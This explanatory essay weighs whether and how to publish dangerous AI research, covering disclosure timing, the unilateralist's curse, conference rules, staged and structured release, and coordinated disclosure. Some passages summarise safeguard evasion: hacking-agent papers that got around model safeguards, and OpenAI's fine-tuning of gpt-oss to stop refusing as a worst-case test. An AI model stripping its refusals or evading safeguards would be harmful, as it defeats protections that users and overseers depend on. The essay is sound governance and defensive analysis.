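Slow repairs increase the harm from both publication and silence. If a repair takes seven months to reach everyone, publication causes 14 units of harm and silence causes 18, while telling defenders first causes 2. The last figure assumes that attackers can't learn of the flaw from the repair as it spreads, but Lbath and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview could write working attacks on web browsers within hours by studying the public patches.

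The example also assumes that a month of attacks does the same harm no matter how the attackers learned of the flaw. Publication usually informs more attackers, which is a reason against publishing.

Simulations of the choice between releasing a new AI model to everyone and giving it to defenders first support the same conclusion as the table. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a head start for defenders was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulated cases, depending on the model. But the simulation assumes that the adversary stays one generation behind during the head start, which means assuming that the secret holds. According to Commey, a head start works only if defenders have their protection in place before attackers get an equivalent model and before the public release.

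### The unilateralist's curse

Shevlane and Dafoe exclude from their analysis the argument that withholding research is pointless because another team will soon publish the same thing, since every team could make this argument. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

A further problem arises even when every team thinks only of the common good. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider cases where any member of a group can act alone. If each acts on its own judgment, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and the group acts too often. They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

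One example is the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew it, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked it out and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than the knowledge would.

Suppose that releasing something would do more harm than good, and that each of n independent teams has a probability p of wrongly deciding to release it. All of them decide correctly with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one team releases it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If each team has a 10% chance of error, this is 41% for five teams, 65% for ten, and 88% for twenty.

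The unilateralist's curse can affect even very reliable people if there are enough of them. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, raised the possibility that it explained why scientists had synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and imagined one scientist in 100 pursuing work that no one should do. If each of 100 scientists independently had a 1% chance of making that mistake, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them would make it.

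Shared norms help because they take the decision away from the most optimistic team. If the ten teams voted and released only with at least six votes in favour, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 65% to about 0.015%. Bostrom and colleagues suggest holding such a vote, imagining how one would go, or deferring to an existing law or institution. They summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that a team can follow the norm without changing its mind about the danger. American microbiologists followed a similar norm in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together.

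A team can reduce the problem on its own, but not by enough. It might reason that its decision matters only if every other team stays silent, and that their silence would suggest it has overlooked something. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* models what happens when every team reasons this way. In one case, 15 teams each judge correctly 75% of the time whether a paper would do good. If each team follows only its own judgment, the chance that at least one publishes a harmful paper is 99%. If they all consider what the others' silence would suggest, a team that thinks the paper would do good publishes it only about 15% of the time, and the chance of a harmful release falls to about 43%. A majority vote would reduce it to under 2%.

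The unilateralist's curse can also suppress good research. If any one of ten reviewers can block a paper, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a useful one, they will block about 65% of useful papers. Giving everyone a veto replaces the risk of publishing harmful work with the risk of suppressing useful work.

### Do teams make independent mistakes?

The 65% figure assumes that the ten teams make mistakes independently. AI researchers read the same papers and move between the same few companies, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If the teams always reasoned identically, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance of a wrong release would be 10% however many teams there were.

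Teams' judgments are presumably partly shared and partly independent. Suppose that the teams share one judgment in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half. The chance of a wrong release is then about 38% without a vote and about 5% with a majority vote. Voting still helps, but much less than when all judgments are independent, where the chance with a majority vote is 0.015%, because a vote can't correct a mistake that everyone shares.

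Agreement among advisers can mislead when their judgments are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million cases, but with a correlation of 0.5 between the hidden variables behind their judgments, they were all wrong in about 1.5% of cases. A group that wants to reduce the unilateralist's curse therefore needs people who think differently, not just more people.

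Some critics reject outright the advice to conform. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action has mostly done good, and objects that people often cite the curse to stop others from acting. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg as a hard case for their own view. He leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought a leak would be wrong. They reply that history may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that a fair vote might have included people outside the government.

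Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a more useful limit, which is that the curse matters where society doesn't already check individual optimism. Many kinds of optimism do face such checks. A chemist can safely propose a doubtful drug candidate, for example, because years of trials will catch its side effects. Armstrong's examples of areas without checks are rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and Armstrong thought future AI would be all three at once.

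### The case against withholding

Withholding knowledge protects nobody if attackers already have it. Attackers used to be unlikely to know about a software flaw that someone else had found and kept private. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of undisclosed flaws each year, or about 1.4% in the 90 days that finders commonly give a maker to fix one.

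AI has made that estimate look out of date. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, the official instructions for reporting flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, now tells people to treat any bug they find with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find the same bug, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, wrote that such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret" (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*). In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and someone tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended.

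Rediscovery isn't automatic, however. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether other models could find six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview when given the files containing them. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. That was in May, and newer models would probably do better. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model released four months after Mythos Preview reached its first partners, built complete attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's own comparison, against 14% for Mythos Preview.

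Even the Linux developers, who make the fix public, ask people never to post the reproducer, a working demonstration that triggers the bug. Some attackers could use a demonstration but could not find the bug themselves, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging the risk only by the most capable wrongdoers. The evidence of rapid rediscovery comes from software, which a model can search easily, so it is a weak reason to publish a laboratory result that few groups could reproduce.

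Keeping a discovery secret also keeps it from defenders. A private warning solves this when the discoverer knows who the defenders are, as with a flaw in one company's model. It doesn't work for voice cloning, because everyone who answers a telephone needs the warning. The discoverer can still warn the public without publishing the method, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that such warnings burden people who have no good way to protect themselves, and may make them distrust true information.

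Outsiders also can't check a claim about danger when they can't see the evidence. GPT-2 was small enough for two master's students at Brown University to build and publish their own version, partly to show that OpenAI's caution was futile. Few outsiders could afford to do that with a leading model today. Confidential review by independent experts partly solves the problem, though the public must then trust the reviewers. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that openness lets outsiders see some of what laboratories are working on, which they need to hold the laboratories to account.

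The objection about power is the hardest to answer. *The Progressive* published partly because its staff thought secrecy let a small security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Project Glasswing raises a similar concern because a private company decided which firms could use its model to protect their software. Mosk compares the arrangement to an export control. Some of the benefit did reach other firms' software. After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on the chosen firms' software reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the software of other non-Chinese firms.

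In June 2026 Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, but it still chose them, and its terms still barred companies controlled from China or Russia. A discoverer can limit its power to choose who gets access by announcing in advance when exclusive access will end. That works for a software flaw that defenders can repair in the meantime, but there is no such date for knowledge that will stay dangerous, so somebody has to keep deciding who may have it.

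## Who decides whether research is published

The authors usually decide whether to publish. A researcher can post a paper and its code online before any journal or conference has seen them, and people outside the team may never know there was a choice to make. Employers can forbid their staff to do this, conferences can reject a paper, and outside committees can advise on what to leave out. These groups all know different things about the work and have different reasons to want it published or withheld.

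| Who decides | What they know best | What they gain from publishing | What they gain from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | How the method works and where it fails | Jobs, citations and grants | Little, apart from avoiding a public backlash |
| Employer | Its own unpublished projects and any misuse of its products | Reputation, recruits and wider use of its tools | A lead over rivals, and fewer embarrassing findings |
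| Journal or conference | How the work compares with the rest of the field | Attention and prestige | Less risk of a scandal |
| Outside committee | How someone might misuse the result, if its members are well chosen | Very little | Less risk of blame |

Authors understand their own methods best, but Partnership on AI notes on its publication-norms project page that researchers rarely have training in risk assessment. Researchers who withhold a paper also risk losing credit, since another team may publish the same discovery. As a partial remedy, the Partnership suggested that a researcher could publish a cryptographic hash of the unpublished paper (a short code computed from its exact text) and use it later to prove that the paper existed by then.

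An employer can know more than an author does, including about unpublished projects that would make a result more dangerous. Its motives are also the most mixed, because releasing free tools can win it users, keeping research secret can protect its lead, and it can describe either choice as responsible.

The main argument for an outside committee is that it has little to gain either way. But its members know only what the applicants show them, and they probably expect more blame for letting a harmful paper through than for stopping a useful one. The best-known example is the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on biological research that someone could misuse. It recommended redacting parts of some research on bird flu, then reversed itself after seeing a revised manuscript, so nobody found out whether the original advice would have been followed.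 A committee at one institution also has no say over a team elsewhere with the same result, so it does little about the unilateralist's curse unless other institutions follow the same rules.

### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

AI researchers had no agreed way to settle the argument over GPT-2, and the Partnership on AI spent about two years discussing what the norms for publishing research should be. It held small consultations, a workshop with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and another at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and studied how biosecurity and computer security handle risky findings. Some participants thought the consequences of research were not a scientist's concern, while others felt responsible but didn't know what to do.

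Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) came out of these discussions. Rosie Campbell led the project and the writing. Contributors included people from Google, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and Facebook gave feedback. The Partnership says the text does not represent the views of any member organisation.

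It makes two recommendations to each of three groups:

- Researchers should report what is new in their work and why they did it, what its consequences might be, and how much computing it took. (The last figure gives a rough idea of who could afford to copy it.) They should also make a habit of discussing consequences with colleagues.
- Research leaders should review possible harms while a project is still an idea and easy to change. They should also praise people who point out problems, because staff may otherwise fear losing funding or a publication.
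- Conferences and journals should have reviewers check whether authors have thought seriously about consequences. A separate group with wider expertise should decide whether a paper is too risky to publish in full.

Without the separate group, authors would be less frank about risks, because a frank account could keep their paper from being published. The Partnership therefore advises against judging a paper's danger only by the risks its authors admit to. It saw a similar problem with its own rule of thumb that a larger advance deserves more reflection, since authors might then understate their advance.

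A careful discussion of misuse can also be an information hazard. The Partnership proposed that reviewers see the whole discussion and that parts of it be redacted before publication. It expected such cases to be rare, and thought the responsible course for most research was to publish as widely as possible.

The Partnership left its more ambitious ideas for later work. These included an AI counterpart to the biosecurity board and a scale of risk levels like the one biologists use for laboratories, with extra scrutiny for work that helps people impersonate others or makes an activity far easier to do on a large scale. On the project page, the Partnership also proposes a pool of experts, bound by confidentiality agreements, who could advise on hard cases.

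### Impact statements and ethics review

Conferences had begun to act before the Partnership published its advice. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out, some with just "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Authors used words for benefits more often than words for harms. The conference gave them little reason to think hard about the task, though some did.

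NeurIPS also let technical reviewers flag papers for a group of ethics advisers. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) that 13 papers with strong technical reviews went to the advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed a problematic dataset. The review therefore changed only a few papers, and at least some of the problems concerned data rather than dangerous knowledge.

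In 2021, after one year, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors report, among much else, whether they have discussed possible harms. The Partnership welcomed the checklist, which was already public when its own paper appeared. Other conferences were making similar changes. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, "strongly encourages" authors to discuss consequences in its 2022 rules, according to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022). It is therefore hard to credit any of these changes to the Partnership alone.

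The current rules still resemble its advice. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook makes the checklist compulsory and tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about possible harms. It also asks authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. Reviewers can send a paper for ethics review, but only the programme chairs, not the ethics reviewers, can reject it, and only in extreme cases. In its 2026 call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS says such rejections are rare and that it has invited the authors to revise and resubmit. At FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, the programme chairs examine flagged papers and bring in more reviewers if needed.

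This usually doesn't stop the information from spreading. NeurIPS lets authors post a paper publicly before they submit it, so anyone interested may already have a copy by the time an ethics reviewer objects. A conference can still withhold its endorsement, which matters a good deal to a young researcher who needs publications.

Conference rules can also push towards disclosure. The NeurIPS handbook says any code authors submit should run, and if it can't, they must explain why. Its examples of acceptable reasons are specialised hardware and proprietary software. An author could presumably argue that working code would be dangerous, but the handbook doesn't list that reason.

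### Laboratories that keep research to themselves

An employer can prevent publication much more reliably than a conference can. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that studies the dangers of very advanced AI. In November 2018 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, announced that it would keep most new results internal unless someone specifically decided to release them. He argued that the research might produce insights that would help others build dangerous AI sooner. He also argued that researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to judge the danger of every idea or explain it to outsiders as they went.

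MIRI had no AI product to protect, so a commercial motive is unlikely. But its policy had the usual drawbacks of secrecy, and donors had to take the quality of the work largely on trust. In December 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on the research directions the policy was meant to protect, and said it was reconsidering its strategy. By early 2024 it had put public communication and policy work ahead of technical research. Nobody can tell whether withholding the results prevented any harm, because nobody knows what other people would have done with them. The disappointing progress doesn't show that secrecy was to blame, since the problems were hard and progress in open research on them has also been slow.

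In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic could face a six-month embargo, and researchers had to persuade more people before publishing. The researchers described a reluctance to release findings that competitors could use or that made Google's Gemini models look bad.

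Those reasons are commercial, and the safety reasons in the report were narrower. Researchers said that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT for fear that the paper would look like an attack on a rival. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked security papers and said that it published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, is a reason to delay a paper on a particular flaw, but it doesn't explain a general embargo on strategic research.

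A fixed delay in publication is a natural way to protect a lead over competitors. It makes sense for safety only if somebody uses the time to prepare a defence, so a laboratory that cites safety should be able to say who is preparing one and what would end the delay. Keeping quiet about a product's weaknesses because they are embarrassing has no safety justification.

Outsiders seldom get enough information to apply such a test. The Partnership acknowledged in 2021 that legitimate safety concerns are hard to distinguish from efforts to protect intellectual property. It suggested that authors disclose their funding more fully and report any changes their employer made to a paper. NeurIPS now requires authors to declare funding and competing interests but, according to its handbook, not their employer's edits, which would reveal more about a company's influence on what its researchers say.

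### What authors of hacking agents reported

When nobody intervenes, authors seem to recognise danger much more often than they act on it. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined 54 papers that each presented an AI agent for cyberattacks. Researchers built these agents to test computer systems, but anyone who obtains one could use it to attack somebody else's network.

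| What the authors reported | Papers, out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Protecting their own test environment | 49 |
| Recognising that others could misuse the agent | 31 |
| Releasing source code or attack prompts | 27 |
| Getting around a model's safeguards | 9 |
| Taking at least one concrete countermeasure | 8 |
| Telling the model's provider how they got around its safeguards | 0 |

Happe and Cito scored every paper on eleven questions taken from an established guide to ethics in computer research and the 2026 rules of six security conferences. Of the 31 papers that recognised dual use, 12 only mentioned it and 19 gave a concrete example or described an impact. Of the 27 papers that released something, 21 published the source code and six printed attack prompts without the full code.

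Authors counted as taking a concrete countermeasure if they reported a new vulnerability to the software's maker, reported a way around a model's safeguards to its provider, restricted or withheld their code for stated security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers. General advice, such as to harden a system, did not count. Including it would raise the share from 15% to about a third.

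Happe coded all the papers and discussed the difficult cases with Cito. As a check, they had two AI models code the same papers from the same instructions, and both authors reviewed every disagreement. Some decisions still depended on their judgment, such as how specific a piece of advice had to be.

Papers that released their agents' code or prompts recognised dual use more often than those that didn't (19 of 27, compared with 12 of the other 27). Countermeasures were also more common in papers that recognised dual use (seven of 31, compared with one of 23), but the numbers are small enough that this difference could be chance.

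The survey measures what authors wrote, which may differ from what they did. A team might have warned a model's provider privately and not mentioned it. Of the 27 papers that released nothing, 23 gave no information about whether the code was available, and some of their authors may have withheld it for safety. The sample also includes only public papers, so the survey can't show how often researchers build an agent and decide to tell nobody.

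Happe and Cito's review also doesn't measure how much harm the releases did. Most of the agents automated known attacks, and only one paper reported a new vulnerability. That makes the releases less useful to experts, though a beginner might still gain a lot from an agent that carries out the attacks. Happe and Cito found 35 of the papers through a database search and 19 more, all preprints, by following citations to two early papers, one of which they had written. They left out benchmarks and capability evaluations, and their results provide little evidence about other areas of AI.

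Most of the papers also predate the 2026 conference rules. All six security conferences now reserve the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, and one, USENIX Security, requires authors to reduce the harms they identify or list the ones that remain. Happe and Cito doubt the rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them by writing about harm. They want conferences to ask what authors did to prevent it.

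### A procedure for deciding what to withhold

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a way to make decisions about publication open to challenge. Safety researchers, such as a university team that has built a hacking agent and tested a defence against it, would normally have to publish their evidence, but could choose from four levels of disclosure if they had a good reason.

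| Level | What Navaie would allow | What the team might do |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Release code, test methods, overall results and data where the law permits | Publish the agent along with the results |
| Public with redactions | Remove dangerous prompts, weights or attack details and record the reason | Publish the results without the attack prompts |
| Controlled access | Share sensitive material with vetted outsiders under agreed terms | Let another laboratory run the agent and check the results |
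| Delayed release | Announce the work and the reason for the delay now, and release the material later | Publish the agent once defenders are ready for it |

If the team wants to keep back its attack prompts, it would go through these steps:

1. The team convenes a committee. The members include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert on the subject. A company can use its own safety team instead of the outside expert when the relevant knowledge is proprietary. But if the research claims to reduce a catastrophic risk, the company must still bring in an outside reviewer and name that person. Research that will be used to justify releasing a model needs a standing committee that keeps minutes.
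2. The committee fills in and signs a form with five parts. These cover who could misuse the prompts and how, how likely and how bad the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level of disclosure applies, and when to reconsider. If any part is missing, that is itself a reason to refuse the restriction.
3. The committee adds an entry to a public log. The entry gives the level of disclosure, the categories of material withheld, the date for re-evaluation and the names of the members who signed. In this case the category might simply be "attack prompts".
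4. Other people can object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent, or that the re-evaluation date has passed. An objection leads to a second review, and at least half of the new committee must have had no part in the original decision.

The named outside reviewer and the date are probably the most useful parts, because a company can't cite safety indefinitely unless someone from outside agrees by name. But a reviewer whom the company chooses and pays may not be very independent, and the committee could renew a restriction every year for much the same reasons.

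The procedure has no deadline, even for urgent findings. Several people may now discover the same software flaw on the same day, and a team can't spend three weeks recruiting an expert while attackers are exploiting it. The team must either publish before the committee meets, which makes the review too late to help, or wait, which imposes a restriction that nobody has approved. A temporary hold that expired after a few days unless the committee confirmed it would solve most of this problem, but Navaie doesn't propose one.

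The rules are hardest on small groups, which may not know a suitable expert or be able to pay one. Navaie accepts that the paperwork and coordination take time, and that a laboratory that adopts the rules alone is at a disadvantage against its competitors. To reduce the burden, the proposal requires little for exploratory work and the most for research that supports a decision to deploy a model. Navaie also suggests that conferences make the documentation a condition of acceptance, so that everyone who wants to publish there has to produce it. That would add to the work of peer reviewers, whom the Partnership had already described as overstretched in 2021.

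The log could create an attention hazard. An entry listing "attack prompts" for an agent that the team has already described reveals very little. But if an entry showed that a well-known virologist had signed a restriction on "experimental designs", readers would learn that the team had found something worth hiding, and roughly in which field. They would also know whom to approach or whose computer to break into. Navaie argues that a log can record the existence of a restriction and its basic rationale without defeating it. That seems right when the danger lies in the details, but not when the idea itself is the hazard. For those cases, an independent body could keep a confidential log and publish only the number of restrictions, though this would somewhat reduce accountability.

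A larger gap is that the committee meets only when somebody wants to withhold something. A team that sees no danger in its work can publish everything without review. The procedure would restrain a company that hides too much, but it would have done nothing about most of the 27 papers that released code or prompts.

Nobody has yet shown that the procedure works. Navaie tested a related scoring system, which rates how well papers document their evidence, on eight influential papers. A second person scored three of them and gave the same score in 83% of cases. This suggests two people can use it consistently, but it doesn't test whether a committee would make good decisions about dangerous material. Navaie describes the whole code as a proposal and "not a validated intervention". In the last stage of the planned testing, a conference, funder or laboratory would adopt the rules for one group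 of projects and compare the results with those of a group working under existing norms.

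## Releasing models, data and findings in stages or to selected people

Navaie's four levels of disclosure apply to research papers. Developers face a similar choice with models but have more options, because people can use a model without having a copy of it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels, from fully closed to fully open.

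| Level, with an early example | What outsiders get | What the developer can monitor | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed (Google's Imagen) | Nothing, or only an announcement | All use, since only its own staff have access | Everything |
| Staged (GPT-2) | Smaller or more limited versions first | Signs of misuse between stages | Its plans for later stages, but no weights already released |
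| Hosted (Midjourney) | Answers through a website or app | Every request | Accounts, features or the whole service |
| Programming interface (GPT-3) | Answers inside the user's own software, and sometimes fine-tuning | Every request, including requests to alter the model | The same as for a hosted model |
| Downloadable (Meta's OPT) | The weights, sometimes only for approved applicants | Who downloaded it, but not what they do with it | Only future downloads |
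| Fully open (BLOOM) | Weights, training data, code and documentation | Almost nothing | Nothing |

The developer also has to choose whether to give access to everyone or only to approved people. It can enforce that choice on a hosted model by closing accounts, but if people can download the model, it has to trust every recipient not to pass the files on. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. The weights of Meta's Llama also leaked after the company shared them with researchers. In an interview in *Responsible Release and Accountability for Generative AI Systems* (Hendrix, 2023), Solaiman worried that such leaks would lead developers to stop sharing models selectively and close them completely.

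### Structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues that developers should think less about which information to publish and more about what they let people do. A model's weights are a file that people can copy, but a developer can let people use the model without giving them the file, and can limit what they use it for.

Restricting access to a model requires two sorts of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. For example, when OpenAI first offered restricted access to GPT-3, it allowed customers to extract keywords from a passage, prohibited spam and decided case by case whether they could use the model for social media posts. Modification controls stop people from removing the use controls, for instance by retraining the model to answer requests it used to refuse.

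Withholding part of the information is a poor substitute for limiting who receives it. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would say offensive things, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a replacement online could use it fully. Shevlane thinks this is a general problem with technical know-how, because anyone who knows enough to use it for good usually knows enough to use it for harm.

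Developers can also build controls into a model that runs on the user's own computer. Researchers have encrypted weights so that the model works only with a secret key, and have built models that stop working properly if anyone alters them. Shevlane calls this approach an uphill struggle and prefers to keep the model on the developer's servers.

One objection to structured access is that it gives the developer a great deal of power, especially if the developer also sells the service. Shevlane replies that open release gives people the freedom to use a model but no say over how others use it. It also doesn't necessarily help the weak. Even if handcuffs became widely available, the police would still make the arrests, and an employee can't put the boss under AI surveillance. This is a good argument against assuming that open release spreads power evenly, but it doesn't show that a company should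 decide who gets access. Shevlane suggests that governments could set the rules, or that an independent body could host many developers' models and apply the same standards to all of them.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced four sizes of GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November.

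During those nine months OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse, but only a few had explicit plans and it saw no large-scale misuse. These people seemed to know little about machine learning, and they discussed misuse less by mid-May. OpenAI thought that press coverage of its own announcement had prompted the discussion, so the warning seems to have been a small attention hazard. OpenAI could not see what states or organised criminals did in private, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

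Four outside partners studied the larger versions before the public got them:

- Cornell University tested whether people believed the model's fake news. Readers found hand-picked articles from the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time. For the two largest versions the figure was about 75%, similar to real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found that the last increase in size made less difference than the one before it.
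- The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing. The resulting models wrote consistently in the style of each ideology, and an existing detector often missed their output.
- The University of Oregon examined biases in the model's text.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied how well statistical methods could detect the text after fine-tuning.

The Cornell follow-up weakened the case for holding back the largest version once the second largest was out.

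The partners agreed to report on their research every four weeks and to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. This limit gave the partners some protection, though OpenAI still decided whether a criticism of its own model was safe to publish.

Other people could also build the model themselves. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The two students at Brown published theirs. OpenAI mostly couldn't find out how far other attempts had got, so it was hard to judge what a further delay would achieve.

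Many researchers thought OpenAI's decision to hold back the large GPT-2 model was publicity. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative, with some saying that the model was nothing special. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* reported that François Chollet, who created a popular machine learning library, was among those who called the decision a fear-mongering publicity stunt. Another researcher, Matt Gardner, complained that journalists had seen the large model in advance but that, as far as he knew, no outside researchers had. People in AI policy were more favourable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that many of them welcomed the attempt to develop norms, even if this particular model wasn't very dangerous.

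Gardner's complaint is fair, because a company worried mainly about misuse would have had more reason to brief researchers than reporters. But the company also spent nine months monitoring and negotiating with universities, which is more work than a publicity stunt would need. No one can tell whether the delay prevented any harm, because the absence of visible misuse could mean that the caution worked or that it was unnecessary.

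Staged release was a crude way to control misuse. The smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and OpenAI had no control over them after release, so Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access. Waiting between stages helps only if the developer is prepared to stop when it learns something bad. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly so that outside auditors would not fear losing access if they reported something unflattering.

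### Open-weight models and the gpt-oss test

A developer can't recall or update model weights that people have downloaded. Before release, it therefore has to assess how dangerous the model could be after changes by the most capable person who might misuse it, and that assessment has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. Before the release, it tried to make the larger one as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The researchers trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained one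 version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles.

They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below its "High" danger level. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 once, by one point, and scored lower on the rest. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. In cybersecurity, it never beat o3, and every model tested failed completely at attacking simulated networks unless it received hints.

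OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the altered model did not reach the "High" level in either field, and that another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most biology tests. The company released the original models, withheld the altered ones and described its methods only in outline.

This was a much better test than checking whether the released version refuses harmful requests, as developers of earlier open-weight models had done in their reports. It may still have underestimated what an attacker could do, because the training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and the team did not try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

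When developers judge a new model by comparing it with other open-weight models, each release can be slightly more dangerous than the last, and a series of acceptable releases can lead to a level of risk that nobody would have accepted at the start. Wallace and colleagues point this out and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. Another limitation is that a test in 2025 can't include the training methods that attackers will have later.

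By late 2026 that risk had grown. Open-weight models are so close behind closed ones that a developer that restricts a powerful model may have less than a year before anyone can download a similar one.

Releasing weights nevertheless has benefits, because outsiders can then examine a model in ways that its developer didn't plan for or wouldn't like. Solaiman cites University of Maryland researchers who used Meta's OPT to develop a way of watermarking AI text. Shevlane thinks that a hosted service could allow much of this research by running approved researchers' tests on a private model, but the developer would still choose the researchers and could end their access.

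Open weights also help smaller companies compete with the few that can afford to train a leading model. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to another company, and the developer can't withdraw the model or change how it behaves. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt open models themselves. These benefits are smaller for the largest models, which need more computing power than most people have. Releasing weights for these benefits is easiest to justify when a model is well below dangerous levels, as most of the models that people want to run at home probably are.

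### Tiered access to protein-design data

Shevlane's examples of structured access include companies that make DNA to order and screen the orders for dangerous sequences. In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening software missed them. People who improve the software need the data behind that finding, but anyone trying to evade it would need the data too.

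Before publishing, the team privately alerted screening organisations and worked with them on better software. It then divided the data and code into tiers by how hazardous they were. Anyone who wants the restricted material applies to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an independent non-profit, whose experts review the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms.

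The restriction has no fixed end date. Under the arrangement, the material's classification can be lowered when appropriate, and another trusted organisation can take over if the first one closes. The team also provided an endowment to pay for the work.

This gives the decision to people who gain nothing from the paper's success, and the money makes the reviews less likely to stop once interest fades. But approved applicants could still pass on the information they receive, as they could with a gated download. The scheme depends on choosing the right people, and a signed agreement mostly deters those whose careers would suffer if they broke it.

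### Coordinated disclosure

For a flaw that somebody can fix, coordinated disclosure allows a much shorter restriction. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets new limits for the software flaws its models find, and 凤凰网's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the detailed terms. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, the process works like this:

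1. Anthropic reports the flaw privately to the company or volunteers who maintain the software.
2. If they don't reply within 15 days, it asks an outside coordinating organisation to help. The previous limit was 30 days.
3. The maintainers have 30 days to fix a flaw of high or critical severity and 45 days for any other. Both limits used to be 90 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the limit is seven days.
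4. Once a patch is out, Anthropic waits another 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install it.
5. If the time runs out without a patch, Anthropic can publish anyway. It will negotiate a longer period for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require changes to a technical standard.

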